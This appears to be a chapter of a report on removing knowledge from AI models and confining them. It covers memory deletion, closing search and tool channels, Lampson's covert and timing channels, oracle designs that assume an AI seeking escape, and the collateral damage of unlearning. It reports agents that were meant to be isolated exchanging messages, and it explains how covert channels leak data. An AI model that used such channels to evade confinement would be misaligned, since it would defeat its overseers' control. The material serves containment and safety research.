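In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", for example, a smaller model marks the date as a fact and stores it in the database as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769. It also inserts a lookup request into the training text just before the date. The training loss excludes the date's tokens, much as loss masking excluded medical tokens in Rathi and Radford's experiment. The model therefore learns to make the request and use the result, with little pressure to memorise the date. When the finished model makes a request, ordinary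 software finds the closest entry and pastes its value into the context window. Zhao and colleagues used this method to build a database of 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia.

Switching off the database then removes such a model's factual memory. One test scored the biographies a model wrote by the share of claims that a trusted source supported, with a penalty for short answers. A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9% with the database and 12.8% without it. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%.

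Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, made the lookups more flexible. Their database stores short pieces of text, and the model searches it with its internal activations, so it doesn't have to put the request into words. These are the scores for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its database |
|---|---|---|---|
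| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard, short questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Without its database, the model did about as badly on the three question tests as an ordinary model of its size. But it completed over a quarter of the T-REx statements correctly, and its biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's. So some facts probably stayed in the weights, though guessing may explain part of these results. For example, one T-REx statement is about a man born in 1968 who "is an Indian", with the next word left blank. A model with no information about him might guess "actor", which is correct.

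With lookups on, the model did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a model that can read and write but holds few facts. But models this small can't do much difficult reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large model would reason well with most of its facts stored outside its weights.

The developer makes one of these models forget a fact by deleting its entry from the database. Both teams did this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, without lowering the models' other scores. In a statistical test, the results were indistinguishable from those of a model that had never learned the deleted facts, but this doesn't show that there was no difference. To look more closely, Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, asked about each fact three times: with the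 database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off.

In 12,228 trials with lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, it gave the answer 0.7% of the time using the original database, and 13.6% of the time using databases that Raeesi and Roed had deliberately filled with near-duplicates. The model had answered only about 33% of questions correctly with the near-duplicate databases intact, so roughly two-fifths of its accuracy survived the deletion. The software looks for the closest match, and the closest surviving entry may contain the same answer. For example, deleting the capital of the United States leaves an entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States".

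The 0.11% figure may understate how much knowledge is stored in the weights. A model trained to look facts up could do badly when it can't, even if it has memorised some of them. A relearning test would be better evidence.

### Agents without their notes

An agent's persistent memory is also an external store, but its entries are much messier than a database of single facts. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on this memory by placing 456 secrets in simulated conversations. Each conversation covered one to three months, and the average length was 2,893 messages. Without memory, a model answered none of the questions about the secrets. With a simple store that kept every message and retrieved the ones that seemed relevant, models answered 91–95%.

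The test's design partly explains the zero. Every wrong option differed from the right one in a single detail, the model could decline to answer, and it had to choose correctly with the options in both orders. So the result shows that general ability can't replace notes when the question is about one particular person.

Agents can also lose part of their memory, with less dramatic effects. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions about a user's past conversations. When the system retrieved one stored passage per question instead of six, the share of correct answers fell from 66% to 46%. Replacing the full messages with lists of key facts lowered the share by only about five points on average, from 57% to 52%. It also made the memory safer, reducing the success rate of attempts to extract a planted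 secret from 73% to 29%.

These experiments measure recall, not how well an agent finishes a long job. Deleting notes doesn't change the weights, so the repair agent's programming skill within a session should stay the same. The number of days it would lose depends on how much of what it had learned it couldn't quickly rediscover, which a recall test doesn't measure.

### Why deleting a record may not delete the information

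The model itself writes most of an agent's memory. The software shows the model new messages together with some old memories, and the model writes new memories from both. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting an original message does not delete the memories that repeat it.

The storage software makes further copies. Deleted rows can remain in unused parts of a database file, deleted items can remain in a search index, and backups keep the deleted data. The researchers also read the code of mem0, a widely used memory system, and found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

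Chen and colleagues tested deletion by planting secrets in 50 conversation histories. After they deleted only the original messages, they could still extract the secret from the key-fact summaries 21% of the time with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. For Gemma, the figure was also 21% when they deleted nothing, so the deletion had no measurable effect on the summaries. In most of the other cases, the secret had never got into a summary.

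Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages brought the figure to zero. So did deleting the secret from the summaries or replacing it with a marker. The test was easy, though, because the secrets were random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 and the researchers searched for exact copies. A summary is more likely to keep a medical diagnosis than a random string, and more likely to reword it, so a search for exact copies could miss it.

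Sometimes no surviving record states the secret, but several of them together imply it. Suppose the repair agent has these five records, and a customer called Ms Rao asks the shop to make it forget that she was charged twice:

1. Ms Rao was charged twice on Monday.
2. Order 5512 was charged twice on Monday.
3. Order 5512 went to 8 Mill Lane.
4. Ms Rao lives at 8 Mill Lane.
5. Ms Rao placed order 5512.

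Deleting record 1 isn't enough, because records 2 and 5 together give the answer. Deleting 1 and 5 isn't enough either, because 2, 3 and 4 remain. Zhang and colleagues state the condition in general. Let D be the records that state the secret, and let each S be a smallest set of other records that implies it. A deletion X works only if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

The deletion must remove every direct statement of the secret and at least one record from every set of records that together reveal it. In this example, the smallest such deletion removes records 1 and 2, though record 2 is also useful evidence about the fault.

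In *MemCut*, at most five deletions besides the direct statements were enough for any secret. The researchers allowed ten, chosen by the agent's own search system or by a model from 20 candidates that the search had found. They then checked the result in two ways, by asking the assistant as usual and by showing the model every surviving record related to the secret. These are the ranges across four models, using the store that kept every message:

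| Deleted | Secrets the assistant gave when asked | Secrets recoverable from the surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct statements | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by search | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by a model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

A better search could still find over 40% of the secrets in the last version, even though a user who tested it by asking questions would conclude that it had forgotten nearly everything. The worst cases were chains that linked different people or companies, with 67–73% still recoverable after the model had chosen what to delete, because a search for the secret's wording misses the links in the middle. Zhang and colleagues built every secret to have several such trails, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in ordinary conversations.

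A running session can also retain deleted information. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a stored record changed nothing in a running agent, because its answer, summary, plan and cache (saved intermediate results) still contained the information. Restarting the session solved this, as did recomputing only what depended on the deleted record, which took 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

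### Deleting everything that came from a record

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, call it "split forgetting" when a deletion works in one place while the information survives in another. In their example, someone's old address passes from a record into a profile summary, and from there into a saved reply. A complete deletion has to cover

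records containing the address ∪ everything derived from them ∪ anything that could restore them.

The last group includes backups. The formula defines the task but doesn't include a way to locate the copies, so if a system never recorded where its summaries came from, no one can be sure that every copy has been found.

They also distinguish three kinds of residue. Content residue is text that someone can still read. Behavioural residue still influences what the agent does, and derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the information from a summary or a learned skill. For example, the repair agent might have written itself a rule to check orders to Mill Lane twice. The rule doesn't mention Ms Rao, but it affects how the agent treats her orders. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes similar leftovers, including saved procedures that stay in use after someone has deleted the record they came from.

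If the company has fine-tuned the model on its conversations, the information may be in the weights too, and deleting notes won't remove it from there. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes changing the memory and the weights together. Xu and colleagues describe a test in which a medical model had a memory of 2,000 entries and was meant to forget 100 items. After the deletion, searches of the memory no longer returned the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. It may have had the answers in its weights, or worked them out from the rest of its medical knowledge.

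Removing a skill from an agent can leave records behind in the same way. Xu and colleagues also describe ToolDelete, a method that changes a model's weights to remove its ability to use chosen tools. The model's score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the remaining tools barely changed. The researchers didn't check for files or messages that the agent might already have created with the deleted tools.

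The agent may also get the information back. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent with a search tool can look the information up again. An agent can also write the information back into its notes from something it overlooked during the deletion, so *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests agents both right after a deletion and again after they have saved new memories.

Deleting every derived note would be safer for Ms Rao but could ruin the repair. If Tuesday's summary contains both her order and the evidence that the database was sound, deleting it removes both. *Agentic Unlearning* warns about this risk to shared notes. Rewriting the summary without her details would keep the evidence, but only if the system still has the other records the summary was based on.

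## What is left when an AI model loses its communication channels?

Deleting an agent's notes may achieve little if the agent can get the same information through a search tool, a shared file or another agent. A developer can close those channels too, but this doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its skills and loses only the information and actions those channels provided.

For the agent repairing the online shop's payment software, the channels might look like this:

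| Channel | What passes through it | What the agent loses if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The owner's instructions and pasted error reports | Any task to work on |
| Answers | Explanations and proposed fixes | Any way to help the owner |
| Tools | Commands, and the results of running the tests | Evidence that a fix works |
| Network | The payment company's current manual, and test payments | News since its training, and the power to act on outside systems |
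| Shared files | Code that people and other programs also edit | Direct access to the code |
| Other agents | A second agent's review of the fix | A second opinion, and anything the second agent can reach |

The last row is easy to overlook. The repair agent still has a route to the network without its own connection if it can send messages to an agent that has one.

### Without search

The effect of losing search is clearest on recent news, which the weights can't contain. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked commercial chatbots five-option questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The models tested both ways scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it.

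Guessing would score 20%, so the disconnected models did surprisingly well on events that happened after their training. The answer options probably helped. In another news test, *LiveNewsBench* (2026), leading models got between 3.5% and 21.5% right offline. The researchers read the correct answers and found that models had sometimes worked them out from older knowledge.

Facts that have changed since training are harder, because the model may remember the old version. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested such facts with questions like which club a footballer plays for. Of the questions it answered, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 23.3% right from memory and 91.8% with search.

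A model with an open channel may not use it well. In one case, Luna ran a single search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Another model, gemma-4-31b, accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when Walters and colleagues put the page in its prompt.

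A bad search tool can make a model less accurate than having no search at all. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy was 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36.1% and 41.0% with two other search tools.

Closing a channel can also change which model is better. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that on French trivia, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% without search and Qwen3.5-9B scored 47%, but with search Llama scored 63% and Qwen 79%. Qwen may have gained more because it wrote better search queries. Developers should therefore test a model offline if they plan to run it that way.

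### Without tools

Some tools give a model information, while others let it check whether its work is right. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested the removal of each kind on tasks that involve writing advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When the researchers removed the tools that ran the model's Lean code and reported errors, a Gemini model solved 1 problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4, down from between 36 and 45. In a separate experiment on 341 tasks, removing the textbook the problems came from made no clear difference overall. The researchers attribute this to how much mathematics the models already know.

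AI models seem to depend on feedback in engineering too. In *SimuVerity* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built simulations of engineering systems. It averaged 78.46 over ten tasks with all its tools, and 7.88 when it could build and compile a simulation model but not run it. The researchers had picked tasks on which Opus 4.8 did well with all its tools, so the drop on an average task would probably be smaller.

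In both experiments, the models evidently retained a lot of knowledge of mathematics and engineering, but they rarely got a long piece of exact work right when they couldn't test it and correct the mistakes.

Other losses are milder. *AgentVista* (2026) tested agents on difficult questions about images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.3% with all its tools and 18.2% with none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17.7% with all its tools and 13.4% with none. The two models relied on different channels. Gemini scored 26.3% with search alone and Claude scored 17.2% with image tools alone, both close to their scores with all tools.

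*Humanity's Last Exam*, a third-party copy of Anthropic's results, lists Claude Mythos Preview's scores on 2,500 very hard questions as 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without them. On these figures, the model can achieve most of its score without tools. Tools can even lower performance. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), most models designed chips worse with tool access than in the ordinary question-and-answer format. The researchers suspect that some models had trouble submitting their work, which required editing files with commands.

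### The confinement problem

So far the channels have been ones that somebody built on purpose. A computer has others. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Suppose the program calculates taxes. Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- **Storage channels.** The program writes the customer's income to a file, and the owner reads the file later.
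- **Legitimate channels.** The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could hide a few digits of the income in the amount.
- **Covert channels.** These are effects that nobody intended to carry information. The program could alternate between heavy and light work, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from how fast the machine runs.

Even permission to read a file can be enough to leak information. Many systems don't let one program have a file open for reading while another has it open for writing. The tax program can therefore open or close a file to control whether the owner's program succeeds when it tries to open the same file, and each attempt passes on one bit (a single yes or no). Lampson counted this as storage, but Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list such locks under covert channels, so the boundary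 isn't firm. The slides also define timing channels, which convey information through when something happens.

Noise slows a covert channel down without closing it. Suppose a receiver watching the machine's speed reads each bit correctly only 60% of the time. A standard result in information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as

1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

where p is the chance of reading a bit correctly. For p = 0.6 this is about 0.029 bits per signal. At one signal a second, that makes roughly 2,500 bits a day, or a little over 300 bytes. This is hopeless for copying a model's weights but plenty for a password.

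Lampson proposed several rules for confining a program. The program must keep no memory from one run to the next, which for an AI agent means no persistent memory. Any program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined, including the second agent with the network connection. Isolating the program from all other programs would be sufficient, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information.

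Lampson's other rule, masking, lets the customer decide what goes into every legitimate and covert channel. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the system slows the program down to an agreed speed. A developer could similarly deliver every reply from an AI model after exactly 60 seconds, so that the delay carries no information. But the developer can't mask the answer itself, because anyone who could fix its content in advance wouldn't need to ask the model. Where full enforcement was too burdensome, Lampson proposed limiting how much information covert channels can carry. A developer can limit how much information an answer carries in the same way.

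### How much a narrow answer can carry

If a model must choose one of k options, its choice carries at most log₂(k) bits. Over n answers, the limit is n·log₂(k) bits. For 10,000 answers with four options each, the limit is 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, which is about a page of plain text.

The options have to include everything a receiver could tell apart:

| What the receiver can distinguish | Bits per answer | Limit for 10,000 answers |
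|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1,250 bytes |
| Four options | 2 | 2,500 bytes |
| Four options or a refusal | 2.32 | 2,902 bytes |
| Four options, each after any of four different delays | 4 | 5,000 bytes |

Free text can carry far more information than a choice among four options. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to about 8,300 bits. Matching that would take over 4,000 four-option answers. A reply that has to read like normal English carries much less, but still far more than one four-option answer.

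These figures limit how much a model can send but are a poor guide to the harm it can do. For example, a model needs only one bit to answer "yes" when someone asks whether a faulty payment system is ready for customers.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a safety proposal around narrow answers. An oracle here means an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They assume the worst about it: the oracle is extremely intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of the outputs it could give would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth oracle works like this:

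1. The designers write a list of allowed answers and leave out any that might lead to a release. For more general questions, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.
2. The oracle picks an answer from the list.
3. The designers act on the answer, wait to see what happens, score it and end the episode.

For example, the list might name some companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best next week. If L is the list, |L| its length and r(o) the rank that the chosen company o turns out to have, the reward is

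R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

The oracle's reward for each answer must depend on that answer alone. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous when combined. Using several oracles brings back the same risk. Suppose 5 bits is the longest safe message and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. This is safe if the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only check the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

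The restrictions that make a low-bandwidth oracle safer also make it much less useful. It could tell the shop's owner which of four possible causes is behind the double charges: the database, the bank, the customer's browser or the program resending slow payments. But it couldn't suggest a fifth cause, explain its choice or write the fix. Five four-way questions could distinguish 1,024 possible causes (4⁵), but the owner would have to settle each question before asking the next.

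The design also suits some questions badly. If investors buy shares in a company because the oracle named it, their buying may make the answer true. Success can also be hard to score, for example when someone asks which of several research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference between their results. This works but requires funding two projects.

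Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It earns a reward only in occasional episodes when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks the answer against later events. In all other episodes, it shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But it can only answer questions whose answers a machine can score later, and its protection comes from how it is rewarded rather than from a narrow channel.

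Both designs are mathematical models of an agent that maximises its reward, and today's language models may not closely resemble such an agent. The designs also assume that the oracle can send information out only through its answers, so anyone who built one would first have to deal with Lampson's covert channels.

### How removal and closure depend on each other

Someone can still give a model the knowledge that was removed from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained on filtered data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested every model twice, once with only the questions ("closed-book") and once with each question's abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

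The filtered model did little better than guessing on closed-book questions, but O'Brien and colleagues report that it came close to the unfiltered model on open-book ones. The small remaining gap may mean that the best answers combine the supplied text with knowledge from training.

The test measures fairly easy reading, with the answer in a short passage that somebody has already found. A person trying to make something dangerous would need to find many documents, notice which ones conflict and fill in what they leave out. The filtered models might do worse at that. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact it is given, but it doesn't show how far a large set of documents can replace training.

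Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, made filtered models resist answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on hazardous papers and then gave it the abstract.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that no method of unlearning can stop users from reintroducing the removed knowledge. In their toy example, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the idea of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

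In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is the forbidden material. The user looks for a prompt that makes

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂),

so that the treated model responds to the material much as the original did. This applies even to exact unlearning, because a model that never saw the material can learn it from the prompt too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. They expect those filters to be imperfect, and point out that a refusal can itself tell a malicious user which recipe is worth pursuing.

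The paper presents an argument but no experiments, and the argument is strongest for ideas that fit in a sentence. One objection is that someone who can define a tiger for the model already knows what a tiger is. A search tool weakens this objection, because the model can then find a definition that the user doesn't have. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user with a search tool could also search without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a capable model can read hundreds of papers in an afternoon.

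Closing channels has the opposite weakness, since a model that knows virology can explain it without a network connection. The two measures cover for each other:

| | Documents within reach | Documents out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject still in the weights** | Uses both memory and documents | Answers from memory, perhaps out of date |
| **Subject removed from the weights** | Can read up on it | Has only its general reasoning |

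A company that runs its own model can control which outside sources the model can use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for a trusted user. This would work much like GRAM's switchable modules, except that the sensitive knowledge would be stored in documents rather than weights. A developer who publishes the weights doesn't have that option, because whoever downloads the model decides what to connect it to.

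### Checking that a channel is closed

The check starts with a list of everything the system can read, write, call or influence, and a similar list for every program and agent it can reach. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever have a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a careful developer treats these lists as incomplete.

Under default denial, software blocks every connection except those on a short approved list, so a forgotten route stays shut unless someone opens it. This only works for traffic that passes through that software. It does not stop information from leaving through a pattern in the machine's workload or a message inside an approved file.

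Physical separation removes more channels. If a computer has no network hardware, a mistake in its settings can't connect it to the internet. If a model has a machine to itself, there is no other program on it to observe the model's workload. People still have to carry questions in and answers out, so the questions and answers remain channels.

The last step is to test from outside, using equipment that the confined system can't alter. Asking the model whether it has internet access is unreliable, because it may not know. Testers can instead place a random code inside the system and look for it outside, or publish one outside and see whether the model can produce it. The code should be random because ordinary questions can mislead. Suzgun and colleagues' disconnected chatbots answered more than half of the questions about that day's news, which could look like a leak. A model has only a one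 in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit code.

Planting a code on one side of a barrier and looking for it on the other can prove that a path is open, but not that every path is closed, because a path may go unused until a system has a reason to use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI test the month before had been exchanging messages, although they were supposed to be isolated.

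## How much of the model's other ability survives?

Removing a capability from the weights, unlike closing a channel, can damage the model's other skills, because many of them use the same weights. Scores on broad knowledge tests often fall by only a point or two, but they can fall much further in subjects close to the removed one and on tasks that require long answers.

### Two skills that share a feature

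A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that stands for something in the text, such as a virus entering a cell. Networks use the same feature for many tasks. Many researchers also think that networks represent more features than they have neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. If that is right, a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features, and switching it off affects all of them.

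Imagine a tiny model in which one number, s, is the strength of a feature for how viruses enter cells. Three skills depend on it:

- making a virus more dangerous, with a score of A = s·a
- explaining vaccines, with a score of B = s·b
- explaining treatments for infections, with a score of C = s·c

All four numbers start at 1, so each skill scores 1. The developer wants A to be 0 and trains the model to minimise A². Lowering s reduces A just as well as lowering a does, so training lowers both equally. When both reach 0.1, A is 0.01, but B and C have also fallen to 0.1.

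The developer tries again with vaccine questions in the retain set, which means minimising A² + (1 − B)². This time A falls to 0 and B ends at 1. But s ends at about 0.79, because training partly made up for the weaker feature by raising b to 1.27. Nothing raised c, so C ends at 0.79 too. (With very small steps, s² − a² − b² keeps its starting value of −1. At the end a is 0 and b is 1/s, so s² − 1/s² = −1, which gives s ≈ 0.79.)

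| Skill | Before | Unlearning alone | With vaccines in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous viruses (A) | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Vaccines (B) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Treatments (C) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.79 |

A developer who tested only vaccines would find no damage, even though the feature is a fifth weaker.

Unlearning can damage a real model's other abilities in many ways. Sondej and Yang point out that a model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by forgetting that fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that an answer should follow the word "is". All three lower the unlearning loss, but the developer wanted only the first.

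Researchers had long suspected that shared features cause this damage, and *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the idea directly. The team trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, using SGTM, the gradient-routing method described earlier, for a different fraction of the training steps in each. This separated biology from other subjects more in some models than in others. The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only a factor of 1.3. The data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model, so this is good evidence that shared features are one cause of the damage, at least in small models.

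A developer may also be able to reduce the sharing in a finished model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes extra training that pushes the activations for forget text away from those for retain text. In the best case, on a benchmark of news articles, a measure of the overlap fell from 92.2 to 11.1, and performance on the retained material did not drop. Ordinary unlearning also worked better after a round of this training that did not try to make the model forget anything.

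### Close subjects suffer most

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the WMDP questions, also measured what else a model lost. The researchers removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity from two open models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. They used a method called CUT, a close relative of RMU. Instead of pushing activations on hazardous text in a random direction, CUT pushes them in the direction that separates "You are a novice at bioterrorism" from "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and likewise for other topics. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly before and after:

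| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

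Guessing would score 25%, so both models lost essentially all their ordinary virology knowledge. Zephyr-7B kept nearly all its college biology. Yi-34B started with higher scores in every subject in the table but lost more than Zephyr-7B in the other three ordinary subjects, including 38 points in computer security.

Zephyr-7B's virology score fell by 29.5 points, but the MMLU average hardly shows this because it covers 57 subjects. If each subject counted equally, the fall would lower the average by 29.5/57, or about half a point. A developer looking only at the average could miss that the model had become of little use to a nurse taking a virology course.

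The same paper removed three school subjects from Zephyr-7B, which shows how much the distance between subjects matters:

| Removed subject | Close subject to keep | Score on the close subject |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |

Physics and mathematics share a lot of reasoning, but CUT evidently disrupted little of what they share. The model lost jurisprudence, the theory of law, almost as completely as it lost law itself.

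*RippleBench* (2025) measured the same effect on a continuous scale by sorting questions by how similar their topics were to the hazardous biology removed from a Llama 3 model. Every method sharply reduced accuracy on the closest topics, and for nearly all methods accuracy recovered as the topics became more distant. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern inside the network, where the retained examples whose activations were closest to those of the forget set lost the most.

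One way to protect these neighbours is to put more of them in the retain set, and *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling them more often during training. However, the WMDP researchers collected retain sets on general biology and computing, then got better results from ordinary Wikipedia text, because text too close to the forget set could teach the model the hazardous material again. A developer therefore has to choose between protecting the neighbours and making the removal thorough. Methods that separate subjects during training, such as GRAM, avoid some of this conflict. GRAM performed close to the level of a model trained on filtered data on the subjects it retained.

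### What multiple-choice tests miss

Choosing between four answers, as MMLU requires, is easier than writing one, so a damaged model can do well on MMLU and still explain things badly. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss. They had a language model write harmless, open-ended questions around keywords from the forget set, and dropped any question that the forget set could answer. For example, if a forget text described mixing chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the unlearned models' replies from 1 to 10.

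They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with hazardous biology as the forget set, and three other methods on Mistral-7B with 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons:

| Method | MMLU | Average grade on neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 53.5% → 53.6% | 7.3 → 3.7 |
| LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent | 53.5% → 51.2% | 7.3 → 3.5 |
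| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retained text | 53.5% → 51.6% | 7.3 → 2.3 |

NPO left the MMLU score unchanged but halved the grade on neighbouring questions. After RMU, 46% of the replies got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or nonsensical. The model couldn't coherently answer some harmless questions, such as how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

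The paper is better known for a more alarming result, that the RMU model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of one set of questions. Ko and colleagues had trained a second model to find questions that would make the RMU model fail. They rewarded it most for sensible questions that drew gibberish, and built the test set from the questions that worked best. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 7.7 on the final 75 questions, so they were fair, but the 98.7% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into such a question.

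Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Training the LLMU model on the questions it had failed brought its grade on neighbouring questions back above 7, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one training method and 90% with another. They then added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the grade on neighbouring questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then down to 2.4 and up to 4.7, and each new model had new questions it couldn't answer. The toy model has the same problem, since adding treatments to the retain set would protect that skill but not the next one.

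Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods and found that some damaged writing much more than choosing. They gave the same tests to two treated versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters:

| Test | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 51% | 53% |
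| GSM8K (written solutions to school maths problems) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 14% | 45% |

The comparison doesn't include the original model, so we can't tell from it how much other ability the model lost to RMU. The NPO version could still pick answers to maths questions about as well as the RMU version, but it could not solve any by writing out a solution.

Fan and colleagues found part of the reason in a smaller Llama model. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to score one letter above the other three. On hazardous questions, NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters down to a similar low level, and the highest-scoring tokens were meaningless. When allowed to answer such a question freely, the NPO version repeated a nonsense string. The RMU version's pattern of scores stayed closer to the original model's.

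Suppression tends to do less damage to a model's other abilities. Fan and colleagues found that training a model to prefer refusals on the forget set left its GSM8K and IFEval scores close to the original's. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. With Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. The MMLU average could still stay high despite a loss in ordinary computer security, as it did with CUT. The damage is also small partly because the capability stays in the weights, where anyone who can switch off the redirection can get it back.

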